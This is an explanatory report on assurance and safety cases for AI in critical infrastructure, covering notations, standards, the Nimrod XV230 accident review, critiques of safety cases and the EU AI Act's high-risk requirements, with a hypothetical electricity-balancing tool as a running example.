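# Trustworthy AI infrastructure: what assurance would have to show

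## What assurance means for AI that other services depend on

AI infrastructure means the AI systems on which a service depends, together with the data, computing, suppliers and people that keep them working. This definition is wider than the one many people use, which covers only data centres and chips. The wider sense matters for safety because a hospital or a power network can lose the use of an AI system while every chip is running normally. This can happen when the supplier changes the model or the one engineer who understood the data feed retires. Hospitals, roads, air traffic control and energy networks increasingly depend on AI systems, and the people who run and regulate these services have to decide whether a particular system is trustworthy enough to depend on. Assurance is the work of giving them grounds for that decision.

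In an electricity network, for example, supply and demand have to match from second to second. When they differ, the frequency of the current moves away from its target, and if it moves too far, protective equipment begins to disconnect power stations or customers. Operators in a control room prevent this by telling generators and batteries to produce more or less, and by holding some capacity in reserve. Suppose their company buys an AI tool that forecasts demand, wind and sunshine for the next hour and recommends, every five minutes, which plants to turn up or down. An operator reads each recommendation and accepts or rejects it. The model is a small part of the AI infrastructure the network now relies on, which also includes the weather service, the meters, the cloud company that runs the model, the vendor that retrains it and the control room operators.

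Engineers call such an arrangement a socio-technical system, one whose results depend on people, organisations and rules as well as machines. Testing the model alone can therefore mislead. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for a US defence research institute, describes an earlier generation of medical imaging software that helped physicians identify cancers in controlled experiments. In clinics, it raised costs without improving detection, and in some cases patients did worse. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. Operators of the balancing tool would likewise study each recommendation during a trial, but after hundreds of quiet nights they might simply click "accept".

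A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. For the balancing tool, the hazard is that operators are unknowingly following recommendations that leave too little reserve. One possible cause is a frozen weather feed, and the harm would be a blackout. Naming the state as well as the cause helps because many different causes can produce the same state and engineers can put an alarm on it.

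The operational design domain, a term from automated driving, is the set of conditions that a system is designed for and that its assurance covers. For the tool, these might be demand within the range of the last five winters, data less than five minutes old, and no more than one major line out of service. Restarting the network after a total blackout would be outside this domain, and a year of good recommendations on ordinary days is no evidence of how the tool would perform during a restart.

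### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, and people can hold it for poor reasons. When American Airlines returned the Boeing 737 Max to service, it told the public that the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. Regulators had no use for this information, as Tate points out, though passengers might well have taken it into account. It could affect people's trust in the redesigned aircraft but had no bearing on whether the aircraft was trustworthy.

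Tate defines trustworthiness by three conditions. When people use the system correctly, it must dependably (1) do its job well and (2) do nothing undesirable, and (3) the people who work with it must dependably use it correctly. Developers most easily forget the third condition. A self-driving car fails it if the driver must take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom, however good the software is.

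On this definition, a system could be trustworthy without anyone being able to show it. Tate compares machine learning to early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it would bear. A network company cannot plan around trustworthiness that nobody can demonstrate, so for infrastructure it is more useful to call a system trustworthy if the available evidence justifies trusting it for a stated use, whether or not people do trust it.

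Assurance is producing, testing and communicating the grounds for confidence in a claim about a system. *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026), a talk from the British safety consultancy Adelard, draws on the international vocabulary standard, which defines assurance in terms of a claim. Anyone assuring the balancing tool therefore has to assure a specific claim about it, such as that it forecasts demand within a certain error, or that it does not lead operators to run short of reserve. Evidence for one of these claims may be useless for the other. Different parties may also need different arguments and different degrees of confidence, because the vendor wants to know about profit and liability, the network company whether the tool is worth its price, and the regulator whether it meets the law.

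### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a stated claim about a system holds in a stated context. A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim is that the system is acceptably safe. A very small one for the balancing tool might read as follows.

- Claim: when operators use the tool, reserve falls below 1,000 megawatts no more often than it did before they had it.
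- Context: version 3 of the tool, within its operational design domain, with two trained operators on shift.
- Argument: engineers have listed the ways in which a recommendation could lead to low reserve; for each, either the tool withholds the recommendation or an operator rejects it in time.
- Evidence: the list of hazards; a replay of five past winters; simulator sessions in which operators received deliberately faulty recommendations; six months of records from a trial in which the tool ran but operators did not see its output.
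- Assumption: the list of hazards is complete, and the vendor does not alter the model without telling the network company.

The claim is a statement that can turn out true or false. "The tool is reliable" is too vague, because two people could agree on every fact about the tool and still disagree about whether it is reliable. The context defines what the claim covers. If the company cuts the night shift to one operator, the assurance case no longer applies, even though the software hasn't changed.

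The argument explains why the evidence bears on the claim, and writing it down shows how much each item can support. The six-month trial shows what the tool would have recommended, but not how operators would have responded. The simulator sessions show how operators respond, but only under observation, which is the weakness in Tate's medical example. The replay covers winters in which the network had fewer batteries than it has now. The evidence is still useful, but the items have to fill one another's gaps, and none of them covers an ordinary, unobserved night with the tool switched on.

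An assumption is a statement that the authors deliberately leave without support, and everything beneath it in the argument depends on it. The most dangerous assumption is that the hazard list is complete, as the British Nimrod aircraft showed. Authors can sometimes remove an assumption by turning it into a claim and supporting it with evidence. For example, the company could require the vendor by contract to give notice of model changes, and install a check that stops an altered model from running. The contract and the check would then be evidence, and the case would no longer rely on an unsupported assumption about the vendor.

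### Two notations and a standard

Real assurance cases contain hundreds of claims, and readers soon lose track of the argument when it is written in ordinary prose. Two graphical notations make it easier to follow. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) describe Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) as the most used in *LLMs as Judges*. GSN began at the University of York in the early 1990s, and its current definition is the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

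In GSN, a rectangle holds a claim, called a "goal". A parallelogram holds a "strategy", the reasoning that leads from a goal to the smaller goals beneath it, and a circle holds a "solution", a reference to an item of evidence. Context, assumptions and justifications each have their own symbol; a justification gives the reason for choosing a particular claim or strategy. A solid arrowhead means "supported by", and a hollow one means "in the context of". For the balancing tool, the claim about reserve would be the top goal, with a strategy beneath it ("argue over each listed hazard") and then one goal per hazard, each supported by a solution such as "simulator report". The arrows may not form a loop, so no claim can support itself. A hollow diamond under a goal marks a line of argument not yet developed.

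Placing two sub-goals beneath a goal in the diagram asserts that if both sub-goals are true, the goal is true. A reader can then challenge either a sub-goal or the inference from the sub-goals to the goal. Even if the tool and the operators deal with every listed hazard, the top claim follows only if the list is complete, so that assumption has to appear in the diagram, next to the strategy. GSN does not provide a way to decide whether the assumption is true. The Safety-Critical Systems Club states that using the notation does not establish the truth of an argument, and it leaves that judgment to the reader.

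Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) has fewer symbols. According to *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, Adelard's account of its own notation, a claim rests on sub-claims, arguments or evidence, and context goes into the text of the claim. The argument box is optional when the step is obvious to the intended audience, though Adelard considers it good practice to include one.

CAE adds a small set of standard steps, which Stroud calls building blocks. Concretion replaces a vague phrase with a precise one, such as replacing "does not endanger the network" with a figure for reserve. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, for instance by hazard or by season. Substitution applies a claim about one object to an equivalent one, such as from the version that engineers tested to the version in the control room. A fourth block covers calculation or proof, and a fifth connects a claim directly to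 evidence. Knowing which block an author has used helps a reviewer decide what to question. For substitution, the obvious question is whether the two versions are equivalent, and they may not be if the vendor retrains its model every season.

GSN and CAE express the same kind of argument, so the choice between them matters less than it may seem. The international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, requires neither. Its current edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), specifies structure and terms. A case has a narrative introduction, a main part containing the top claim and its supporting argument, and a set of evidence items. Each evidence item consists of the document or data itself, its scope, its uncertainty (including the source's credibility) and the assumptions behind it. If the vendor ran the replay of past winters, the entry on uncertainty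 would have to include that fact.

The standard places no requirements on the quality of the contents. A thoroughly bad argument can follow its structure. Its definition of an assurance case is more demanding, and calls for an argument that is convincing and also "sound", meaning that the conclusion follows necessarily and every premise is true. Few arguments about a power network could meet that test literally, and elsewhere the standard softens it: authors should claim only as much validity and confidence as the argument supports, in proportion to the risk. (How to put a number on such confidence is a dispute of its own.)

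For infrastructure, the most useful part of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 may be its treatment of an assurance case as something engineers begin at the earliest stage of a system's life and revise whenever the design, environment or use changes. The new edition of the companion vocabulary, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), is less helpful here because it explicitly leaves out the concepts needed to assure a service that someone operates and manages on an ongoing basis, such as electricity balancing.

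### Where safety cases came from

Safety cases are older than the notations used to write them. In Britain, the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 made it unlawful to run a nuclear plant without a licence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation still works under that Act, and its standard licence conditions require an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and arrangements for reviewing the case periodically.

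Other hazardous industries followed, mostly after disasters. Wilkinson (2002), an official in Australia's offshore safety administration, traces the sequence in *Safety Cases*. In 1974, an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people. The British ideas that came out of it influenced a European directive after the 1976 Seveso accident in Italy, and from 1984 British manufacturers with major hazards on site had to write safety reports. Offshore oil and gas followed later, after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 men. By the time Bishop and Bloomfield wrote *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*, railways and military systems also needed explicit safety cases.

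The change was partly in legal technique, from prescriptive rules, which specify a solution, to goal-setting rules, which set a required result and leave the method to the factory. Wilkinson's example of a prescriptive rule is a British regulation of 1965 that barred anyone from using a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. An example of a goal-setting rule is that "every dangerous part of machinery" must be securely fenced, where the factory works out which parts and how. Once the law sets goals, someone has to show that the chosen means achieve them, so the regulator needs a safety case. The plant's operator writes the case, on the principle that those who create a risk should control it, and the regulator challenges it. After the case is accepted, running the plant in any way other than the one it describes is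 an offence.

Wilkinson says the main benefit of a safety case comes from writing it. While preparing one, the operator of a 1970s oil platform realised that long stretches of pressure-relief pipe had no emergency shutdown valves, which nobody had noticed before, and spent about £6 million on modifications. He also reports that inspectors found well-run installations with poor safety cases, and poor installations whose safety cases made conditions look better than they were. Either mismatch could also occur with a balancing tool, so a regulator would have to visit the control room as well as read the safety case.

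### A checklist for the same tool

A compliance checklist is a list of requirements fixed in advance, each marked as met or not met. The checklist for the balancing tool might contain six requirements.

1. The vendor has tested the forecasts on at least two years of data.
2. The average forecast error is below 3 per cent.
3. An operator can reject any recommendation with a single action.
4. The tool logs every recommendation and the operator's response.
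5. Every operator has completed the training course within the past year.
6. The vendor holds a current information-security certificate.

An assessor using this list checks whether six statements are true. Reviewing the assurance case is harder, because the reviewer has to judge whether the evidence as a whole is good enough for the claim about reserve. The tool could pass all six items without anyone having tried to judge that. Each item is sensible by itself, but checking them separately can miss hazards that no single item covers. The average error could be below 3 per cent even if the error were 20 per cent on the one evening when a storm arrives early. The reject button could work perfectly while recommendations reach the screen forty seconds before the deadline, leaving an operator no time to think.

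The two methods also differ in who decides what counts as enough. The people who write a checklist decide this beforehand, perhaps years before the tool existed, and leave the assessor little discretion. In an assurance case, the company proposes what is enough and a reader accepts or refuses, so the method depends on that reader. Wilkinson thinks a safety case regime cannot succeed without a competent, independent regulator who has the legal power to stop the activity. It is not obvious that every regulator has the staff to do this for AI tools in a control room.

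Assurance cases also miss things, partly because the people who write them usually want the system to go ahead. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) names three weaknesses of current practice: confirmation bias (the tendency to look for support and overlook contrary evidence), writing the case after the design is finished, and treating it as paperwork. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviews practice in six British industries and discusses the criticism that safety cases have themselves encouraged a "tick-box" attitude. So a company can fill in an assurance case as mechanically as a form, though the case will be longer and possibly more persuasive.

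A safety case certainly takes more work than the six-item checklist, which an assessor could probably finish in a day or two. Yu and colleagues note that a large case can take months to write and maintain, and cite the one for an air traffic control system, which can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Expert review is also slow, and tired reviewers may correct the presentation without examining the argument. Yu and colleagues tried to speed up reviews with four language models and found that human reviewers were still necessary, though all four models are now well behind the best available.

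Good checklists do some things that assurance cases do poorly, though guidance on AI sometimes treats checklists as outdated. *Argument-based assurance cases*, guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator (ICO) that is under review after a change in the law, contrasts assurance cases with an older approach that applied general standards to everything and often made governance a retrospective box-ticking exercise. That is a fair criticism of bad checklists. But a checklist item often exists because something once went wrong, so a company that has never had the accident still gets the lesson. Because every company faces the same items, a regulator can compare companies, and a fluent author will find it hard to argue a requirement away. Almost anyone can also verify the items. Many people credited the power press regulations with a dramatic fall in accidents, although Wilkinson believes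 that active inspection had much to do with it.

He also doubts that anyone did the detailed research needed to isolate what made those regulations work. The evidence for safety cases is not much stronger, and Sujan and colleagues call for more research on both their effectiveness and their cost. The preference for assurance cases in complex systems therefore rests mainly on the reasoning that nobody can write the right checklist in advance for a new system whose hazards depend on its setting. That seems correct for AI in a control room, but it is a weaker reason to drop the checklist for parts of the system that are not new, such as access control or logging.

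In practice, compliance with standards and claim-based justification can be combined. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 accepts laws, standards and project records as evidence, and Adelard gives "because wiring conforms to relevant electrical standards" as an example of an argument. *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?* explains that British nuclear licensees have to produce a safety case, and that where a safety system depends heavily on software, the regulator's principles call for compliance with appropriate standards as part of that case. In the form Stroud describes, one "leg" of the justification covers whether the manufacturer followed the relevant standards and makes up for any shortfall. The other consists of tests and analyses by people independent of the manufacturer, and the company may not count the same technique in both.

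Meeting a requirement usually supports a narrower claim than the requirement's place on the list suggests. Stroud's everyday example is the MOT, the annual British roadworthiness test. A car passed in April 2026 with a nail in its front tyre, which the inspector recorded as something to monitor, and the certificate runs for a year. The pass is good evidence that the car met the test's requirements that day, but poor evidence about the tyre in November. Similarly, item 3 on the checklist supports the claim that an operator is able to reject a recommendation. Showing that operators do so in time also requires the simulator sessions.

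The argument also helps the company judge how much a failed requirement matters. If two operators have let their training lapse, the checklist records only that item 5 is not met. In the assurance case, trained operators are part of the context, and rejection by an operator is one of the two defences against a bad recommendation. The lapse therefore undermines the main claim on every shift those two work, so the company has a reason to change tonight's rota before it books their training.

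## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case that missed the hazard

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, just after refuelling in mid-air. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguishing system. The aircraft exploded, and all 14 people on board died. Eighteen months earlier, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) and its contractors had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, after nearly four years of work.

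The accident shows how the safety case method can fail. It did not involve AI, but engineers now use the same method for AI systems. The Defence Secretary appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and he published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

### Fuel beside a hot pipe

A duct in the Nimrod carried hot air from the engines through the lower fuselage, where pipes could reach 400 degrees. Part of it ran through a compartment next to a fuel tank. According to the review's executive summary, which Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces, fuel most likely overflowed during the refuelling, collected in this compartment and caught fire on the duct. A leaking fuel coupling was the next most likely source of the fuel.

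Engineers had created the danger in stages. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original duct in about 1969. British Aerospace connected an extra air-conditioning unit to it in about 1979 and installed permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. Jones and Wilson (2016), in *Guidance on the Conduct of Aircraft Zonal Hazard Analysis (ZHA)*, use the term "zonal hazard" for an unsafe interaction between two systems caused by their proximity. An engineer who checked the fuel system and the hot-air system separately might well have passed both.

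There were warnings. Fuel leaks were so common in the 1970s and 1980s that people stopped being alarmed by them. In November 2004, the hot duct on another Nimrod ruptured, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". The safety case was still unfinished, so there was time to include the incident as evidence.

### Who wrote it, who checked it and why they signed

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases of the safety case. The MOD's Nimrod project team, which managed support for the fleet, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft at its home base had no part in the work, and very few of them knew that the safety case existed.

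BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot duct, was in both groups. Many of the open entries contained only a vague recommendation to do more work. So the fatal hazard was on the list, but nobody had properly assessed it. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task and deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards remained open.

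Anyone who read the reports carefully could have found this out. The MOD had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project, and the team did not read the reports carefully or otherwise check the work. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting, and later signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

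Haddon-Cave's main explanation is that almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore saw the safety case as paperwork about a question they had already answered. He also blames years of reorganisation and budget reductions at the MOD, whose logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20 per cent in five years.

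The 30 years of flying were weaker evidence than they appeared. The permanent refuelling equipment was only about half that age, the RAF had been using the fleet much more heavily since the late 1990s, and the aircraft were getting older, so much of the record came from conditions that no longer applied. Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss of XV230.

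### Paper safety and the "risk case"

Haddon-Cave used the term "paper safety" for the wider problem of organisations producing documents at the expense of making equipment safer. He listed a dozen faults in military safety cases generally. The documents were too long, partly because bulk helped consultants justify their invoices, and their language was obscure. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and they cost more than the risks warranted. Project teams routinely hired outside consultants, some of whom had never seen the aircraft or vehicle, and involved its operators too little or not at all.

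For older equipment, safety case writers often searched decades-old design papers and described the machine as designed, ignoring wear and age. They wrote to satisfy a regulation, in a format so mechanical that secretaries at some consultancies did the job. They argued that the equipment was safe when they should have asked what might make it unsafe. Auditors checked the process but neglected the substance, and the finished document went unused.

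These faults also occurred outside the armed forces. Lord Cullen had heard many of the same complaints during his inquiry into the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. A former railway inspector told him that auditors tended to follow the paperwork instead of checking what was happening in practice.

Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the MOD to keep them under a new name, the "risk case". People inside the armed forces would write it, with a major role for front-line operators and maintainers. It would be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". Each type of aircraft would have a single risk case for its whole life. He defined a risk case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP". ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable", the British test under which an operator must keep reducing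 a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

The proposal changes the main claim. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, had advised that a safety case should argue "the risks are controlled" rather than "the system is safe", and should show where more work is needed. With 40 per cent of the hazards open, the Nimrod team would have found it harder to sign a claim that the risks were controlled. But a complacent team can assume that risks are controlled as easily as it can assume that an aircraft is safe. The short definition also drops the "structured argument" in the older military definition, which leaves a reader less to check.

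The MOD accepted most of this. In his December 2009 statement, *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave welcomed its acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. The new name was one of the four it rejected, on the grounds that "name changes will add confusion". The ministry's replies appear in *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, the MAA External Audit Panel's 2012 review of the new military aviation regulator. The MOD adopted the new definition for aviation and agreed that front-line staff should help write safety cases. It agreed only "in principle" to bring the work in-house, since manufacturers would still supply the initial safety case for a design.

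Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator to own each risk case. The MOD instead gave ownership to "duty holders", the officers responsible for operating the aircraft, and had the regulator audit them. This was probably an improvement, because a regulator that owned the risk case would have been checking its own work.

The auditors found that front-line staff were increasingly involved, but did not examine in detail whether safety cases had become shorter. The MOD rejected the name "risk case" but little else about the idea, although *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes risk cases as rejected.

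### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, doubts that better habits can fix safety cases. She summarised her reasons in an engineering mailing-list thread, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, after publishing *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Her main reason is confirmation bias. She thinks most of the published safety cases she has seen are incorrect, and she blames this bias. Reviewers share it, so adding a second reader does not remove it. She also says regulators could not realistically have the expertise needed to evaluate safety cases. Unless the bias can be countered, she expects prescriptive rules based on past accidents to work better than asking officials to judge each argument separately.

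The Nimrod case supports her point about bias. People had concluded that the aircraft was "safe anyway" before they looked, which helps explain how a project team could rate H73 "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave has a related worry about GSN diagrams, because they begin with the goal the author wants to reach. He had seen some that were yards long, and warned of a "false comfort in complexity".

The accident fits the rest of her argument less well. The hot duct hazard was missed because BAE Systems left the assessment unfinished and concealed how much remained, and because two other organisations failed to read the reports, not because of bias. A prescriptive rule banning fuel lines near hot ducts might have helped, but someone would still have had to inspect the aircraft.

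Leveson's own method for finding hazards is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which begins by asking how a system could cause harm. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Then they draw the system as a set of controllers, which may be people, software or organisations. Each controller gives commands and receives information about their effects. For every command, the analysts ask whether it could lead to a hazard in any of four ways:

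- the controller does not give the command when it should
- the controller gives the command when it shouldn't
- the command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- the command stops too soon or continues too long

An "unsafe control action" is any combination of command and circumstances that could lead to a hazard. The analysts then look for ways it could happen and write requirements to prevent them.

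For the electricity-balancing tool, the hazard is again too little reserve. Shutting down a gas plant is unsafe when the wind is about to drop, because the plant may take hours to restart. An operator might do it anyway if the weather feed had frozen an hour earlier, while the wind was strong. The tool would forecast plenty of wind power and recommend the shutdown, and the operator would accept because nothing on the screen showed the age of the data. The model would be calculating correctly and the operator would be following the training, so testing either one alone could miss the problem. The analysts might require the tool to display the age of its weather data and to withhold shutdown recommendations when the data are more than five minutes old.

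On the Nimrod, STPA's question about whether an action continues too long might have led analysts to ask what happens if fuel keeps flowing into a full tank, though it is easy to pick the right question after an accident. STPA also depends on people finishing it, and a team convinced that the Nimrod was safe could have left 40 per cent of an STPA table blank. Once an STPA is complete, someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and defend that decision to a regulator. A company can use both methods, STPA to find the hazards and a safety case to justify the decision.

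### The reply from York

Defenders of safety cases concede much of the criticism. Kelly, who did much of the early work on GSN, described seven "traps" in a 2008 article, three years before Leveson's paper, and Haddon-Cave recommended the article to the nuclear engineers. Kelly thought the biggest trap was treating the document as the goal. Another is the "apologetic" safety case, in which the writers explain away an awkward fact because redesigning the system would cost too much. He also warned that projects often have nobody who can challenge a safety case, even when they have someone who can write one.

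The York researchers propose starting the safety case while engineers can still change the design, and challenging its argument as it is written. Hawkins turns this into a procedure and illustrates it with an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, which the safety case's author treats as a proposition to test. The first layer of argument divides this claim into the risks of low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Before adding another layer, the author must look for reasons why this one might be wrong, decide how to deal with them and make the changes. Some engineers record these doubts in the safety case itself, as "defeaters". Independent reviewers then examine the result, possibly several times during development, and the author updates it when the pump or its use changes.

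Hawkins also separates arguments about risk from arguments about confidence, such as claims that the staff were competent or the testing tools reliable. The risk argument should include only claims about something in the chain of causes leading to a hazard. This rule might have made H73 easier to see among the Nimrod paperwork.

Building the safety case alongside the design answers the complaint that safety cases come too late to change anything, but this was not possible for the Nimrod, which entered service in 1969 and got a safety case more than 30 years later. For such systems, McDermid and Kelly advised engineers to look at current operations, find the hazards and identify where controls are inadequate, rather than try to reconstruct the safety case that the original designers should have written. A network company that buys a finished AI model is in much the same position, since it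 can change how operators use the model but probably not how the vendor trained it.

Independent review is a weaker safeguard against bias than it sounds. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but its independence did little to help because nobody there had read the reports. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson agrees with Leveson that confirmation bias is important and says it is why the British and Australian offshore systems, which he helped to develop, rely so heavily on rigorous challenge by the regulator. He considers Nimrod a seriously flawed version of the safety case method and thinks Leveson relies too much on that example.

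A competent regulator with the power to refuse permission has more reason to look for faults than an adviser working for the customer, but it can still share the industry's assumptions. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. The York procedure therefore seems likely to reduce the bias but may not eliminate it.

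### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Neither side has good data for its claims about accidents. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that she gave no source for this and that published North Sea figures did not support it. But those figures start in the late 1990s, several years after the offshore rules took effect, so they cannot show whether the rules made a difference.

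In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reviewed the research and concluded that the evidence for the value of safety cases was poor. All three work at York, where much of the method originated, so they had no obvious motive to reach this conclusion. The main study they found was a 2017 report for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, who reviewed the literature and interviewed people about their experience with assurance cases. Few of the works in that literature review were systematic empirical studies. Other authors describe successful large projects that used safety cases, such as the Channel Tunnel, but Habli and colleagues regard these accounts as little more than detailed anecdotes.

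Britain's offshore rules have been studied more than most. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, assessed its own rules in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, which combined companies' figures for the cost of compliance, a workforce survey and an analysis of the risk to people offshore. In 2003, the consultancy Vectra reviewed the literature on the perceived benefits and disadvantages of the British regime. In the passages Wilkinson quotes, Vectra found good support for the view that the rules had improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way. Opinions on safety culture were mixed, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. These findings make it plausible that safety cases prevent accidents, but identifying more hazards does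 not establish that there were fewer accidents.

Stronger evidence would be hard to get. Major accidents are rare, and a country that introduces safety cases usually changes its regulator, technology and training at about the same time. Everyday injuries are more frequent, but Wilkinson notes that they do not track the risk of a major disaster. Researchers also cannot easily have a company assure the same system twice, with and without a safety case, because doing it once is already expensive. Most other safety methods have the same problem. Habli and colleagues therefore think the useful question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and in what circumstances.

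Habli and colleagues sketched a study of aircraft software that would compare a safety case in GSN, a detailed log of hazards, and the records that engineers produce under the standard for civil aviation software. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to assess how well the engineers understood the software's possible contribution to hazards. They would then count safety events caused by the software over five years of operation. One hypothesis is that a clearer argument makes very little difference for conventional wheel-braking software on a piloted aircraft, but reduces such events for software that taxis an unmanned aircraft autonomously. If that is right, safety cases would be most useful for novel systems, including much of the AI now entering control rooms. Habli and colleagues were unsure whether industry would pay for such a study, and thought it would be more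 feasible to observe individual companies at work.

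## The EU AI Act: proof by meeting a list of requirements

The European Union's AI Act gives companies a list of requirements, whereas a safety case leaves the company to work out what it must prove. Before a company can sell an AI system that the Act classes as high-risk, it must show that the system meets each requirement. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that the Act takes this approach from European product-safety law, the rules behind the CE mark on toys and lifts.

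### Which infrastructure AI is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI. Point 2 covers "safety components" in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to Recital 55 in the Act's preamble, a failure of such a component could endanger lives on a large scale and disrupt ordinary social and economic activity.

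The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, rewrote the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only improves efficiency or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would be dangerous.

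The European Commission's draft guidelines add another condition, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The organisation using the system must be a "critical entity", meaning its government has designated it under a separate directive on resilience. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one water company and outside these rules at another.

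The electricity-balancing tool would probably not count as high-risk. In the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, software that forecasts energy demand is not high-risk where other systems handle the core safety functions. Nor is a tool that forecasts grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes, under human supervision. The Commission accepts that a fault in this tool could mislead people and affect grid stability, but sees no direct link between the tool and the harm. Software that looks for anomalies in grid data to support decisions about stability or shutdowns, however, is high-risk. An operator might struggle to see the difference, since both tools give advice that somebody may act on. The classifications could still change. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission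 has promised final guidelines by the end of 2026.

An AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network is one of the clearer examples of a high-risk system. Suppose a vendor sells software that estimates the pressure throughout a town's pipes using readings from a few dozen meters, and raises an alarm when the pressure falls so low that dirty groundwater could seep in through cracks. Under the Act, the vendor is the "provider" and the water company is the "deployer". The software would still be high-risk if an employee checked every alarm, because human involvement does not change its intended purpose, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the draft.

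### From risk management to the CE mark

Most of the duties fall on the vendor. Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for the product itself:

- Risk management (Article 9): the vendor identifies foreseeable risks, such as the software mistaking a burst main for heavy demand, reduces them and tests the result. This work continues throughout the product's life.
- Data (Article 10): the training and test data must suit the intended use. Records from flat towns with plastic pipes would be a poor basis for a hilly town with old iron ones.
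- Technical documentation (Article 11): the vendor compiles a file on the system before selling it and keeps the file up to date.
- Logs (Article 12): the software automatically records events, so that people can later trace what it did.
- Instructions (Article 13): the vendor tells the water company what the software can do, how accurate it is and where it is known to fail.
- Human oversight (Article 14): staff must be able to understand the output, override it and stay alert to the danger of relying on it too readily.
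- Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15): the software must reach an appropriate level of each and keep it up over its life.

The proof is in the technical file, which describes the design, data, tests, choice of performance measures, risk management and plan for monitoring the product after sale. Under the Digital Omnibus, smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up. The vendor also needs a quality management system under Article 17, consisting of written procedures for areas such as design, testing, data and incident reporting.

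The next step is conformity assessment, the formal procedure for showing that the product meets the requirements. Some biometric systems need an assessment by a "notified body", an outside organisation authorised by a government. For infrastructure, the vendor assesses its own product through a procedure called internal control, as the European Commission's *Article 43* sets out. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The vendor verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, compares the technical file with the requirements, and checks that its development process and monitoring plan match the file. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers the product.

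The first outsider to read the file may therefore be an official who asks for it after an accident. Even the Nimrod project had an independent adviser, although that adviser was not diligent. The Commission can later require outside assessment for infrastructure, taking into account how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

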